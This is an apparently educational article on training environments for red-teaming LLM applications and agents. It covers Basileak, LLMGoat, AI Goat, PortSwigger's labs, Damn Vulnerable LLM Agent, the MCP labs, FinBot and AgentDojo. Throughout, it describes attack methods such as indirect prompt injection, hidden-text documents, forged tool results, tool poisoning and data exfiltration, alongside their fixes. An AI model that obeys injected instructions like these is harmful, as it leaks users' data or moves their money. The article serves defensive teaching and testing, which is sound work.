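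The trainee works through six stages. In the first, the model should refuse. The others cover claims of authority, requests to redact a text, supposed debug modes, requests to list things, and extracting a secret piece by piece. A correct attack earns a flag and a hint for the next stage. The model may repeat a fixed refusal up to three times before it complies. OWASP says this teaches trainees that scripted refusals do not stop a persistent attacker.

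Training a model to fail on cue is difficult. The project gives its current version 74.5 out of 100, a C, on its own test of 50 prompts. A higher score means that the model fails more reliably in the intended way, not that it is more secure. At this score, a trainee's attack may sometimes fail even when it is correct.

People can also learn only so much from such a model. The SQL injection in DVWA has the same cause and the same repair as one in a real web application. But Basileak reveals its secrets because its developers trained it to do so when a message fits one of the twelve categories. An ordinary model has had no such training and may not reveal secrets in response to the same messages. Persistence works on Basileak because the developers decided that it should, so its success there is weak evidence that it works on other models.

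Beginners can still learn to recognise the main kinds of attack from it, as medical students learn from an actor with a list of symptoms. But beginners should not conclude that claiming authority will work on a commercial chatbot, or that retraining is a better remedy than keeping secrets out of the model's reach.

Basileak may be more useful for testing red-teaming tools. Anyone building an automated attacker or a scoring program needs at least one target known to be breakable. If the program reports that Basileak resisted every attack, the program probably has a bug. The 74.5 still matters here, because the tester should first confirm by hand that the chosen attack works.

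*LLMGoat*, from the security company SECFORCE, puts an ordinary model, by default Google's open-weight Gemma 2, into ten challenges, one for each risk on OWASP's list for LLM applications. Most of the flaws are in the application around the model, so trainees can look there for a cause and a fix.

LLMGoat needs at least 8 GB of memory, and SECFORCE recommends 10 to 12 processor cores for anyone who has no graphics processor and wants to avoid long waits. It handles one user at a time, so a class of thirty needs thirty copies. Trainees can replace the model by putting another model file in a folder, which makes it easy to see how much of a challenge's difficulty comes from the model. However, trainees who use different models are not doing the same exercise.

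### When an attack fails because the model is weak

The main objection to small local models is that a failed tool call can look like a successful defence. If a trainee hides an instruction in a payment description and the mock bank's assistant does not act on it, the model may have resisted the injection, or it may have followed the instruction but written a tool call that the executor could not parse. Both look the same on the screen, so the trainee may conclude that the bank has a defence it does not have.

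The available measurements suggest that the worry is reasonable, at least for complicated tasks. Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two other open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The three models scored between 54 and 76 out of 100 on MCP Atlas, which tests tool use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. None scored above 24 on the banking tasks in τ³-Banking. A mock bank with two tools is far simpler, so these scores do not mean that the models would fail there. But Basileak and Ministral 3 8B are about a quarter of the size of these models and will probably do worse.

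Attack results are much easier to interpret alongside a measure of how well the model does routine jobs. Meta also ran a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does such jobs while reading material that contains attackers' instructions. Attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Qwen 3.6. The models scored 94.2%, 90.8% and 92.7%, respectively, for completing the routine jobs.

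If the attackers' tasks are about as hard as the routine ones, dividing the injection success rate by the routine completion rate roughly corrects for differences in competence. The corrected rates are about 30%, 28% and 43%, in the same order. Gemma 4 was slightly less competent than the others, but that does not explain why fewer attacks succeeded against it. The correction would matter for a much weaker model. If a model completed 40% of routine tasks and followed 20% of injections, its corrected rate would be 50%, and it would look far less secure.

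A trainer can check more directly by requesting what the attacker wants as a user entitled to it. In the mock bank, the trainer would log in as the other customer and request the same transactions. If the assistant can't fetch them for their owner, its failure to fetch them for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack. The trainer should repeat this check, preferably in conversations as long as the trainees' own, because even thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

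The log of tool calls then helps separate the remaining cases. If the model wrote a valid call and the tool rejected it, the application's defence worked. If the call was malformed, the model followed the attacker's instructions but got the format wrong, and a better model would probably have completed the attack. Many serving programs can prevent malformed calls by forcing a valid format, although the model can still choose the wrong tool or account number. If there was no call, the trainer has to read the answer and any visible reasoning.

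A model can seem less capable than it is because of how the trainer set up the server. The llama.cpp server divides its total context, the number of tokens it can hold, equally among its users. With thirty users and a total of 131,072 tokens, each gets 4,369, and a conversation that grows by 200 tokens a turn runs out on the 22nd turn. Meta warns that no error appears when this happens with Muse Glimmer. The model just gives no answer, which a trainee could easily mistake for a refusal. Meta also warns that the model can't make several tool calls at once if the client stops at the end-of-message marker instead of the end-of-turn marker.

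A weak model can also make an ineffective attack look successful. If it loses track of its system prompt after a few turns, it may hand over the transactions regardless of what the trainee tried. To check for this, the trainer can hold a few long, innocent conversations with the assistant and see whether it still breaks its rules.

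## The case for a deliberately vulnerable application: documents and retrieval

Trainers who prefer a deliberately vulnerable application think the system around the model matters more than the choice of model. Their best support comes from Microsoft, whose AI red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel et al. found that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks. An attack that works on the bare model may fail on the product, and a tester who looks only at the model will miss flaws in the filters, databases and cloud services around it.

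In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to identify the application's internal functions. It then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made the model write a script that called those functions. When run, the script extracted users' private data. Another operation involved a conventional software flaw rather than an AI one. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, and a malicious video file could make the service send requests to internal systems. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

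Still, the evidence is thinner than "100 products" suggests. Bullwinkel et al. argue from experience rather than from a count of failures. In four of their five case studies, which cover illegal content, scams, replies to people in distress and gender stereotypes in generated images, the weakness is in the model. The argument for practising on applications is much stronger for stolen data and unauthorised actions.

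The case is also stronger for people who will have to repair what they break. Few of them can retrain a commercial model, but many can change a database query. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice for 2026 is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. Trainees can practise setting those limits only if they have an application to change.

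### A small application, step by step

Suppose the mock bank's assistant also answers questions from a collection of documents. This kind of RAG application has six steps, and a trainer can plant a flaw in each.

First, a program loads each file and extracts its text. The planted flaw is that it accepts files from anyone. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains instructions in white text on a white background. A recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the extracted text includes the instructions, and the assistant follows them and recommends an unqualified applicant. The fix is to restrict who can add files and check them for hidden text before accepting them.

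The program then splits each document into pieces, perhaps a few hundred words long, because a question usually concerns only one passage. If the designer records the access rights for the document but forgets to copy them to the pieces, a search can show passages from a confidential memo to people who aren't allowed to open the memo itself. *OWASP LLM top 10*, a guide from the cloud security company Wiz, recommends labelling each document with its permitted users or groups as it enters the system, and keeping the label on every piece.

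Next, an embedding model turns each piece into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The trainer can make deletion incomplete at this step, so that a deleted document's vectors stay in the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, describes such an index, where an attacker could recover some of the deleted text from the vectors. Rebuilding the index removes the leftover vectors.

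When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a vector too and retrieves the nearest pieces. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For a question with vector (3, 4) and a piece with vector (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. A different embedding model would give different scores, which matters when repeating an exercise.

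The formula does not depend on who is asking. As Wiz points out, one question can retrieve both a public FAQ and a confidential personnel record. The flaw to plant here is a missing access check.

The program assembles the prompt from the operator's rules, the retrieved pieces and the user's question. A trainer can paste the pieces in without labels, so that an instruction in a document looks like one from the operator. Marking where each document starts and ends, and telling the model to treat it as data, makes attacks harder but doesn't remove the flaw, because the model still receives everything as one text.

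Finally, the chat page displays the model's answer. The flaw is that the page treats the answer as web code rather than plain text. If hidden instructions make the model include an image from an attacker's server, the browser requests that image automatically, and the requested address can contain data from the prompt. Wiz cites EchoLeak, where Microsoft's Copilot leaked secrets through a displayed answer without the user doing anything. The fix is to escape the output, so that the browser shows code instead of running it, and to load images only from approved addresses.

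### Three documents and two users

Amira is a customer of the mock bank and Ben is a branch manager. Both ask the assistant what a replacement card costs and whether the bank ever waives the fee. The collection has three documents, each short enough to be a single piece, and the assistant retrieves two pieces for each question. The similarity scores are invented.

| Document | Content | Who may read it | Similarity to the question |
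|---|---|---|---|
| Fee page | A replacement card costs £10 | Everyone | 0.84 |
| Memo | Managers may waive the fee for customers who threaten to leave | Managers | 0.81 |
| Forum post | Advice on lost cards, with a hidden instruction to add a link to a fake login page | Everyone | 0.73 |

Without an access check, both users' prompts contain the fee page and the memo. If the designer adds a system prompt instruction not to discuss the memo with customers, the memo is still in Amira's prompt, and its secrecy depends on how the model responds to whatever she types. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a teaching page from a company that makes web-testing software, warns designers not to rely on such instructions. Bullwinkel et al. go further and advise assuming that a model will output any private information it receives.

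The better repair puts the check in the retrieval query. The database searches only the pieces that the user's group may read and returns the two nearest. As in the bookshop repair, the group comes from the login session. Amira's prompt then doesn't contain the memo, so the model cannot reveal its text even if she gains complete control of the model.

| Design | Retrieved pieces in Amira's prompt | Retrieved pieces in Ben's prompt |
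|---|---|---|
| No check | Fee page, memo | Fee page, memo |
| Rule in the system prompt | Fee page, memo | Fee page, memo |
| Check after retrieval | Fee page | Fee page, memo |
| Check in the retrieval query | Fee page, forum post | Fee page, memo |

Once the repair removes the memo, the forum post moves up to second place and its hidden instruction reaches Amira's prompt for the first time. The access check worked correctly, because she is allowed to read the post. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the general point that checking a user's identity before retrieval does not stop malicious instructions in documents the user may see. A trainee who retests only for the memo would miss that the repair has exposed customers to phishing.

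Checking after retrieval also keeps the memo out of Amira's prompt, but leaves her with one piece instead of two. In a large collection, this can ruin the search. *Securing the Agent* (2026) measured a filter of this kind that leaked nothing, but the share of relevant pieces it found in the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 pieces to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Presumably, pieces the user could not read had taken nearly all the places before the filter ran.

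Retrieving extra pieces helps up to a point. According to *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a program that retrieves α times as many pieces as it needs is left with too few when more than 1 − 1/α of them are off limits. For example, a program that retrieves eight pieces to keep two has α = 4, so it is left with too few when more than three-quarters are off limits.

Checking permissions late can also reveal that a document has been withheld. If Amira gets two sources for most questions but only one when she asks about waiving fees, she can guess that a restricted document covers the subject. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) warns that the order of results can also reveal information if the system ranks restricted text before it checks permissions.

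Published figures on checking permissions after retrieval seem to conflict, probably because they count different things. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, whereas *Securing the Agent* found no leaks. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises the argument behind the higher figure, which is that the permission check must come before any learned component. On that view, restricted text that reaches a ranking model is already exposed, even if a later filter keeps it from the user.

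Putting the check in the query is less disputed. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, kept the permissions and the vectors in one PostgreSQL database. Liu and colleagues report that this reduced leaks between tenants (separate organisations sharing the system) from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. The check still depends on correct labels, so a memo marked "everyone" by mistake would reach Amira.

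Without a check, the leak rate was 0.2% in that experiment but 52% in *Securing the Agent*, which used artificial documents that were nearly identical in meaning across tenants. At 0.2%, a trainee would have to ask about 500 questions to expect a single leak, so a trainer planting this flaw should write the restricted documents on the same subjects as the public ones.

### AI Goat and the OWASP list

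AI Goat contains most of this pipeline. The AI Security Consortium built it as a mock online shop with products, orders, reviews and a chatbot named Cracky, and it runs locally on Mistral 7B. It includes nine guided labs and nine challenges with flags. (Orca Security's unrelated AI Goat is a toy shop that runs on Amazon's cloud.)

For the poisoning exercises, the trainee writes a false document in the shop's knowledge-base editor, copies it to the vector database and asks Cracky about it. Mohammad warns in *Getting Started with AI Goat* that the document has no effect until the trainee has copied it across and switched on retrieval in the chat window. This is useful to learn early, since an attack can fail simply because the application never retrieved the document.

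The trainee can repeat each attack at three defence levels. Level 0 has no protection. Level 1 checks the input, classifies the user's intent and filters the output. Level 2 adds NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's system for enforcing written rules about a conversation. These guardrails around the model don't change who may edit the documents or which pieces the search returns. A trainee who only moves between levels could easily conclude that a better filter is the way to fix a poisoned knowledge base. The trainer should add an exercise in which trainees restrict edit access to the documents.

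AI Goat organises its labs by the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. The order changed considerably in the August 2026 edition. The table combines the new ranking from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* with the labs that Mohammad lists.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | AI Goat labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 3 |
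| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | None |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | None |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | None |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 3 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 1 |

The lab counts in the table add up to 17, so some of the nine labs must count towards several risks. AI Goat's home page lists seven categories covered in one place and all ten in another, but only seven matches the labs.

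The three gaps matter more than they did in 2025, because those risks now rank third, fourth and sixth. Supply chain flaws come from other people's models, data or software. Unbounded consumption covers requests that cost the operator far more than they cost the attacker. A trainer could fairly easily add an exercise on unbounded consumption to AI Goat by giving trainees a token budget and asking them to use it up with one question. An exercise on excessive agency needs a different target, a chatbot with tools that can do some damage.

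### PortSwigger's web labs

PortSwigger's labs treat the model as another part of a website. *Web LLM Attacks Portswigger labs*, by yashfren, describes four labs. Two concern the functions the model can call. The other two cover indirect prompt injection through text written by users and unsafe display of the model's output.

PortSwigger's lab *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs* is a good example of a flaw that spans several components. The trainee posts a product review containing web code. The product page escapes the review, so the code doesn't run there. But the shop's chatbot also reads reviews, and it may repeat the code when another customer asks about the product. If it does, the chat window doesn't escape the answer, so the customer's browser runs the code, which deletes their account.

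Someone testing only the review page would find it safe, and someone testing only the model would see it repeat some text. The flaw exists because the developer treated users' text as untrusted but the model's text as safe, even though the model's text may come from users. The fix is to escape the chatbot's answers as the product page escapes reviews.

The lab's chatbot detects crude attacks and warns the customer about them. It sometimes misses an attack, which makes the exercise solvable, so its warnings are a less reliable defence than escaping, which works the same way every time. PortSwigger uses a live model and says it cannot guarantee how the chatbot will respond, so a trainee may have to rephrase a correct attack.

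PortSwigger also advises giving a model only the data that its lowest-privileged user may see. In the mock bank, this would mean removing the memo from the collection, so Ben could no longer ask about it. Filtering the pieces for each user applies the same rule to each request and keeps the assistant useful to managers.

### Building the target before breaking it

In *Red-Team Your Own LLM API*, a 2026 university lab, students have 45 minutes to write their own vulnerable application. It is a small service with a fake key in its system prompt, tools that only print what they would have done, and a function that summarises any web page. The service does not check its output or limit its spending.

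They then spend 90 minutes attacking it. The lab requires at least twelve attacks, including three that hide instructions in a web page and one that makes a single request unusually expensive. Students record the result of every attempt, including the failures.

Students spend another 90 minutes on repairs, in a fixed order. They first remove the secret from the system prompt. They then restrict the tools, require human approval for destructive actions, and check the format of every tool call. Finally, they label untrusted text, escape the output and cap spending. This order makes sense because the first repairs limit what a successful attack can achieve, while labelling untrusted text only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

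Students rerun all their attacks and note which repair stopped each one. This is the most valuable part of the exercise, because a student who adds six defences at once and sees the attacks fail hasn't learned which defences were necessary. In the last 45 minutes, students turn each successful attack into an automated test that runs whenever someone changes the code, so that a later edit can't bring the flaw back unnoticed.

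The lab's sample test fails if the answer contains the fake key or the words "system prompt". Once the student has removed the key, the answer will almost never contain it, even if the model obeys the attacker completely. Checking for "system prompt" would fail a good refusal such as "I can't share my system prompt". Students would do better to test for the harm itself, such as an unapproved tool call or a request to an outside address.

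Students earn marks for reporting honestly which attacks still work. The lab assumes they won't be able to stop prompt injection entirely, and asks them to show that it can no longer do any harm. The instructions call the claim to have solved prompt injection "the wrong one".

The service has no document collection and only one kind of user, so students don't encounter the access flaw from the mock bank. Adding three documents and two logins would fix that with little extra work.

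### The objection that planted flaws are too tidy

Trainees can pick up bad habits from planted flaws. A trainee who knows that a flaw exists will keep looking until they find it and then stop, whereas a real application might have no serious flaws or several. AI Goat's labs also provide example prompts and explain what to look for. The outdated FFmpeg in Microsoft's video service was a real flaw, and a tester trained to run through a list of prompt injections would probably have missed it.

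Simple practice applications can also make an attack look easier than it is. *Confundo* (2026) reports that many earlier attacks that poison document collections work only when the documents are short enough to avoid preprocessing, and that slight rephrasing can halve their effectiveness. The three documents in the mock bank would go into the index whole, which favours the attacker. Trainers can get a fairer picture of poisoning by using documents of realistic length and letting the application split and clean them as a real one would.

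A trainee who retests a repair with only the original attack could also overestimate how well it works. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries. Liu and colleagues then tested a filter that removes short runs of text copied from protected documents. The filter eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker allowed three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

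The trainer controls much of this. The trainer can withhold the list of flaws, or give some trainees a copy with the usual flaw already repaired, so that "I found nothing" is sometimes the right answer. A second trainee can retest each repair with new attacks. The trainer can also easily leave an outdated component in the application without mentioning it.

For beginners, the tidiness is mostly an advantage. Amira's missing access check has one cause and one fix, and a trainee can see both in the retrieval query. In a large product, isolating the same flaw might take days.

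A trainer can't plant a flaw they don't know about. Students who build their own service will probably add a few such flaws by accident, but their own mistakes are hard for them to notice. They would learn more by attacking each other's services. The university lab allows attacks only on a student's own deployment, so the class would first need to agree on who may attack what.

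## Deliberately vulnerable agents: tools, permissions and simulated services

AI Goat's chatbot can leak a document or repeat false information, but it has no tools that could do further damage. An agent can move money, delete files and send email, so its most serious flaws usually concern which actions its tools will perform and which users they will perform them for.

### The agent loop

Suppose a customer asks the mock bank's assistant for their recent transactions. The program around the model sends it the system prompt, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model writes that it needs the customer's ID first, followed by a call to the tool `GetCurrentUser`. The program runs the tool and appends the result, say customer 1, to the text. The model reads the whole text again and writes a call to `GetUserTransactions` for customer 1. The program runs that tool and appends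 the transactions, and the model writes the answer on its third run.

Developers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning plus action. The agent cycles through thoughts, actions and observations, where an observation is the result of a tool call.

The model's only record of its tool calls is the text that the program sends back to it. In the mock bank, as in many agents from 2023, that text also contains the customer's messages, so a customer can type something in the format of a tool result and the model may treat it as a real one.

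*Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) describes how Donato Capitella, a WithSecure consultant, used this weakness against the bookshop's chatbot. The shop gave refunds for orders that had not arrived within two weeks. Capitella supplied invented order dates in the chat. The model treated them as the shop's own records, and the agent refunded orders that did not qualify.

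Commercial APIs now usually send tool results as separate, labelled messages, which makes the results harder to forge. Capitella recommended an early version of this format, OpenAI's ChatML, but warned that it was imperfect. Labels help much less against indirect prompt injection. If an attacker puts an instruction in a payment description, the transaction tool returns that text, and the label correctly identifies it as a tool result.

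### Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent

WithSecure adapted the mock bank from its BSides London challenge so that people could practise forging steps in the agent's loop. It is a small program with a chat page, two tools and a database, and it uses LangChain, a popular library for building agents. Starlog reports that the chat page appears to show the agent's reasoning. A real bank would hide this, but it helps a trainee see at which step an attack failed.

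Both flags depend on the customer number that the model passes to `GetUserTransactions`. For the first flag, the trainee gets the model to pass a valid number that belongs to someone else. For the second, the trainee gets it to pass database code instead, which makes the query return a user's password. The second is harder because the model may reject a value that doesn't look like a customer number, or may refuse to display the password.

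The README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms includes working solutions to both, under a spoiler warning. Capturing a flag is therefore poor evidence that a trainee understood the flaw, so a trainer grading the exercise should also ask the trainee to fix it.

The project's insistence on GPT-4 was reasonable in 2023. According to Starlog, smaller models often broke the thought and action format before the trainee could attack anything. Many models can now manage two tools, including some that run on one graphics card, such as Muse Glimmer. But a newer model might resist attacks that worked on GPT-4, so it's worth checking before the class starts that both flags can still be captured.

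### Following the customer number

The planted flaw is easiest to see by following the customer number through the bank.

| Step | Where the number is | Can the trainee influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer logs in | The login session | No |
| The first tool returns the number | The text the model reads | Yes, by adding other text |
| The model calls the second tool | The tool call | Yes, through the model |
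| The second tool looks up transactions | The database query | Yes, because the tool does not check it |

The number is trustworthy when it leaves the session, but it then passes through text that the trainee can add to, and the second tool accepts the result without checking it. This is missing authorisation, an old flaw in web applications, where a site might show somebody else's invoice to anyone who changed the number in the address bar.

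The best fix, as in the bookshop, is for the program to take the number from the session. The model's request then contains only "transactions", and the program adds the number when it runs the tool.

Other repairs protect one flag better than the other.

| Repair | Another customer's transactions | The password |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter system prompt | Harder to get | Harder to get |
| A parameterised query | Exposed | Protected |
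| A check of the number against the session | Protected | Protected |
| A number taken from the session | Protected | Protected |

A parameterised query leaves the first flag exposed because 2 is a valid customer number. The check protects the password only if the tool makes it before running the query. Taking the number from the session protects the password because the tool no longer accepts text from the model. That protection would disappear if a developer later let the tool accept a search term, so the bank should use a parameterised query as well.

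Trainees can test this repair without a model. A short program can log in as customer 1, call the transaction tool directly and request customer 2's transactions. This test gives the same result every time, whereas the results of a chat with the assistant can vary.

The same repair would have prevented the bookshop's refunds. The refund tool should look up the delivery date itself instead of accepting one from the model. In general, if a fact determines what a user may do, the tool should get it from a source the model cannot write to.

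This is harder for users like Ben, the branch manager, who has to look up other people's accounts. His version of the tool therefore needs a customer number. The tool can check that Ben is allowed to see that account, but an instruction hidden in a payment description could still make his assistant fetch any account he is allowed to see.

A session check doesn't help either if the attacker wants something the user could do anyway. Suppose the bank adds a transfer tool, and an incoming payment contains a hidden instruction to send money onwards. When Amira's assistant reads it, the session correctly identifies Amira, and the money leaves her account. To prevent this, the bank would need a confirmation page outside the chat that shows her the recipient and the amount. Capitella also advised human oversight of critical operations.

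### What MCP adds

In the mock bank, the same developers wrote both the tools and their descriptions. With MCP, an agent can connect to a server that somebody else wrote and runs. The server sends a list of its tools, and the agent's program puts their descriptions into the model's prompt. A description should explain what a tool does and what inputs it needs. If it also contains an instruction to do something else first, the model may follow it.

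*Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)*, by harishsg993010, is a set of deliberately vulnerable MCP servers, written in Python, that trainers can use for teaching. It has ten challenges at three levels of difficulty, each on its own network port from 9001 to 9010. harishsg993010 recommends Linux or Docker and warns that the lab is unstable on Windows.

| Flaw | Cause | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
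| Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains instructions for the model | The agent takes extra steps that nobody asked for | Review descriptions before connecting a server |
| Rug pull | The server changes a tool after the user approves it | The approval covers a tool that the user never saw | Save the approved version and ask again after any change |
| Tool shadowing | One server's description affects how the model uses another server's tool | A trusted tool receives the wrong inputs | Keep unreviewed servers away from agents with sensitive tools |
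| Excessive permissions | A tool can reach more data than its job requires | A manipulated agent can read or change unrelated data | Give each tool its own narrow access |
| Token theft | An attacker can read the access token that a tool uses | The attacker can use the service without the agent | Keep tokens out of prompts and tool results |

Saving the approved description does not protect against every change to a tool. An MCP server can run on someone else's computer, and its owner can change what a tool does without changing the description. The agent's operator should therefore also restrict what data reaches an outside server.

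An MCP server usually contains no model, so the trainee has to connect an agent to it. The choice of agent can change the exercise a lot. An agent that asks for approval before every tool call gives the user a chance to spot a poisoned tool, while another might run the call immediately. A class should therefore use the same agent and approval settings.

Kyze-Labs' *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server (DVMCP)* has the same abbreviation. It simulates a company with six departments, 28 vulnerable tools and 38 challenges. The departments make it a more natural setting for exercises on permissions, because a trainee can ask why somebody in one department should be able to use another's tools.

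### FinBot

FinBot combines these flaws in a system with several agents. It began as a smaller exercise on goal manipulation, which OWASP's *Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF)* (2025) demonstrated in August 2025. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes the larger version and calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after OWASP's deliberately vulnerable web shop.

FinBot manages a company's vendors. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a guide to a three-hour workshop, lists six agents and five MCP servers. One agent routes work to the others, which register vendors, assess invoices, review documents, make payments and send messages. The servers imitate document storage, a payment service, email, system administration and tax calculation. All the data is invented, and everything runs in the browser, so trainees have nothing to install.

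In the first two labs, the trainee attacks the agent through the description field of an invoice. FinBot stores the vendor's description in a database and later inserts it into the invoice agent's prompt, next to the company's confidential approval rules. In the first lab, the trainee gets the agent to reveal those rules. In the second, the trainee gets it to approve an invoice of more than $10,000 from a vendor with a low trust rating. Such an invoice should go to a person for review.

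Trainees first submit the large invoice with a plain description, so they have a baseline for judging whether their persuasion made any difference. The agent is vulnerable because the review rule exists only as text for the model to interpret. The developer could fix this by making the approval tool reject such an invoice until a person has reviewed it.

The third lab has the same missing check as the mock bank, with a worse result. A vendor who opens the document storage page sees only their own files. The vendor's chat assistant reaches the same storage by a separate route that does not check who owns a file, so the trainee can ask the assistant to delete another vendor's file. The check belongs in the storage server, where both routes have to pass through it.

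In the fourth lab, the trainee changes the description of the email tool. An administrator then asks the agent to send vendors a routine notice. The agent follows the altered description and fetches the vendors' bank details, puts them in an email and sends them to an outside address over the network. Each of these three tools is ordinary, but an agent with all of them can read secrets and send them out. The operator should check descriptions for changes and remove the network tool, which the agent doesn't need for sending notices.

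The fifth lab is the simplest to repair. The vendor chat assistant can run scripts on the company's server, and there is no good reason for it to have that ability. The operator should disconnect the tool rather than train the model to be more careful with it.

OWASP points out that a vendor's malicious data can also reach administrators' agents and, through shared context, other vendors. The mock bank has only one agent, so trainees can't see this there. A trainer could ask the class to draw every route from the invoice description to an agent that can pay, email or delete something. This exercise would probably teach them more about a large system than another successful injection.

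In the last lab, which covers defence, trainees set up a guardrail that receives each tool call before it runs and can block it. Oakley and Modalavalasa ask them to block any call that changes an invoice's status to "approved". This stops the fraud but also stops the company paying anyone. In a harder and more useful version, the guardrail would look up the amount and the vendor's trust rating, and block only the approvals that need human review. The trainee should then submit a small, legitimate invoice to check that it still goes through. None of the six labs has trainees repair the document storage server, so a trainer should add that exercise too.

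### Canned responses, working copies and real accounts

Every practice agent needs something to respond to its tool calls. The simplest option is a canned response, which is prepared text the program returns regardless of what the agent has done. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives InjecAgent as its main example of this approach. InjecAgent is a benchmark that gives the model one malicious tool result and observes what it does next. This is quick and easy to repeat, but *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) notes that InjecAgent can't measure whether the agent still does its ordinary job, because every tool call is fixed in advance.

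Canned responses also become inconsistent when an attack takes several steps. Suppose a manipulated banking agent transfers £500 and then checks the balance. The transfer tool returns "done", but the balance tool still returns the old figure. The agent may then retry the transfer or report an error, and the trainee learns about a flaw in the simulation instead of the attack.

A working copy of a service keeps state, meaning it records what has changed. After a £500 transfer, the balance is lower and the payment appears in the list of transactions. The trainee can follow an attack from the first document the agent reads to the resulting damage, and the trainer can check the final state to see whether the attack worked. The copy takes longer to build and needs the same permission checks as the real service. If the trainer forgets one, the class may spend an hour exploiting a flaw that exists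 only in the copy.

Some developers have a language model simulate the tools instead of programming them. Debenedetti and colleagues advise against this when testing prompt injection, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the model simulating an email server. It could also work on a model that grades the exercise.

An agent tested on real accounts faces the login pages, spam filters and fraud checks that a copy usually leaves out, so a success is more convincing. But a mistaken email reaches a real person, a payment may be impossible to reverse, and the service's owner may not allow the test. Many payment companies offer test accounts where no money moves, and these are a good option for a team checking its own product. A working copy is usually enough for a course, and a beginner's first exercise can use canned responses.

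### AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks

AgentDojo is the best-known set of simulated services for testing prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues built four environments in Python: an office workspace, a Slack-style messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. In the workspace, for example, the agent's tools can read and change an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive.

Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Injections go into placeholders in parts of the data where an attacker could plausibly write. Debenedetti and colleagues also recorded the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so they could put injections where the agent would read them. This avoids the problem in AI Goat where an attack fails because the chatbot never retrieved the document.

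AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the number of test cases in each environment is the number of user tasks times the number of attacker goals. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the number of cases in a later version, 1.2.1.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
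| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All of the growth was in the workspace, where 560 cases for 40 user tasks works out to 14 attacker goals, up from six. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy of the benchmark, added workspace goals that involve stealing large amounts of data, and the original project adopted them. These goals probably account for most of the increase. The institute also fixed bugs, removed some poor tasks and added a command-line environment for testing whether an attacker can run code.

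The 2024 results are old, but they show how much the environment affects the difficulty of an attack. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. No attack achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two. A trainer can make an exercise harder by giving the attacker control of less text or a goal with more steps.

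The attacker's knowledge of the model also affects the success rate. The standard attack succeeded 45.8% of the time when it addressed GPT-4o as "the model", and 23.7% of the time when it addressed GPT-4o as "Claude". A trainer should therefore decide in advance whether to tell the class which model the agent uses.

One defence in AgentDojo is closely related to FinBot's lesson about unnecessary tools. Before reading any outside data, the agent chooses the tools it will need for the user's task, and the program removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, would lose its tool for sending them. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defence can't help when the task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of cases. An agent that pays a bill needs the payment tool, and a malicious bill can try to redirect the payment.

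### What has extended AgentDojo

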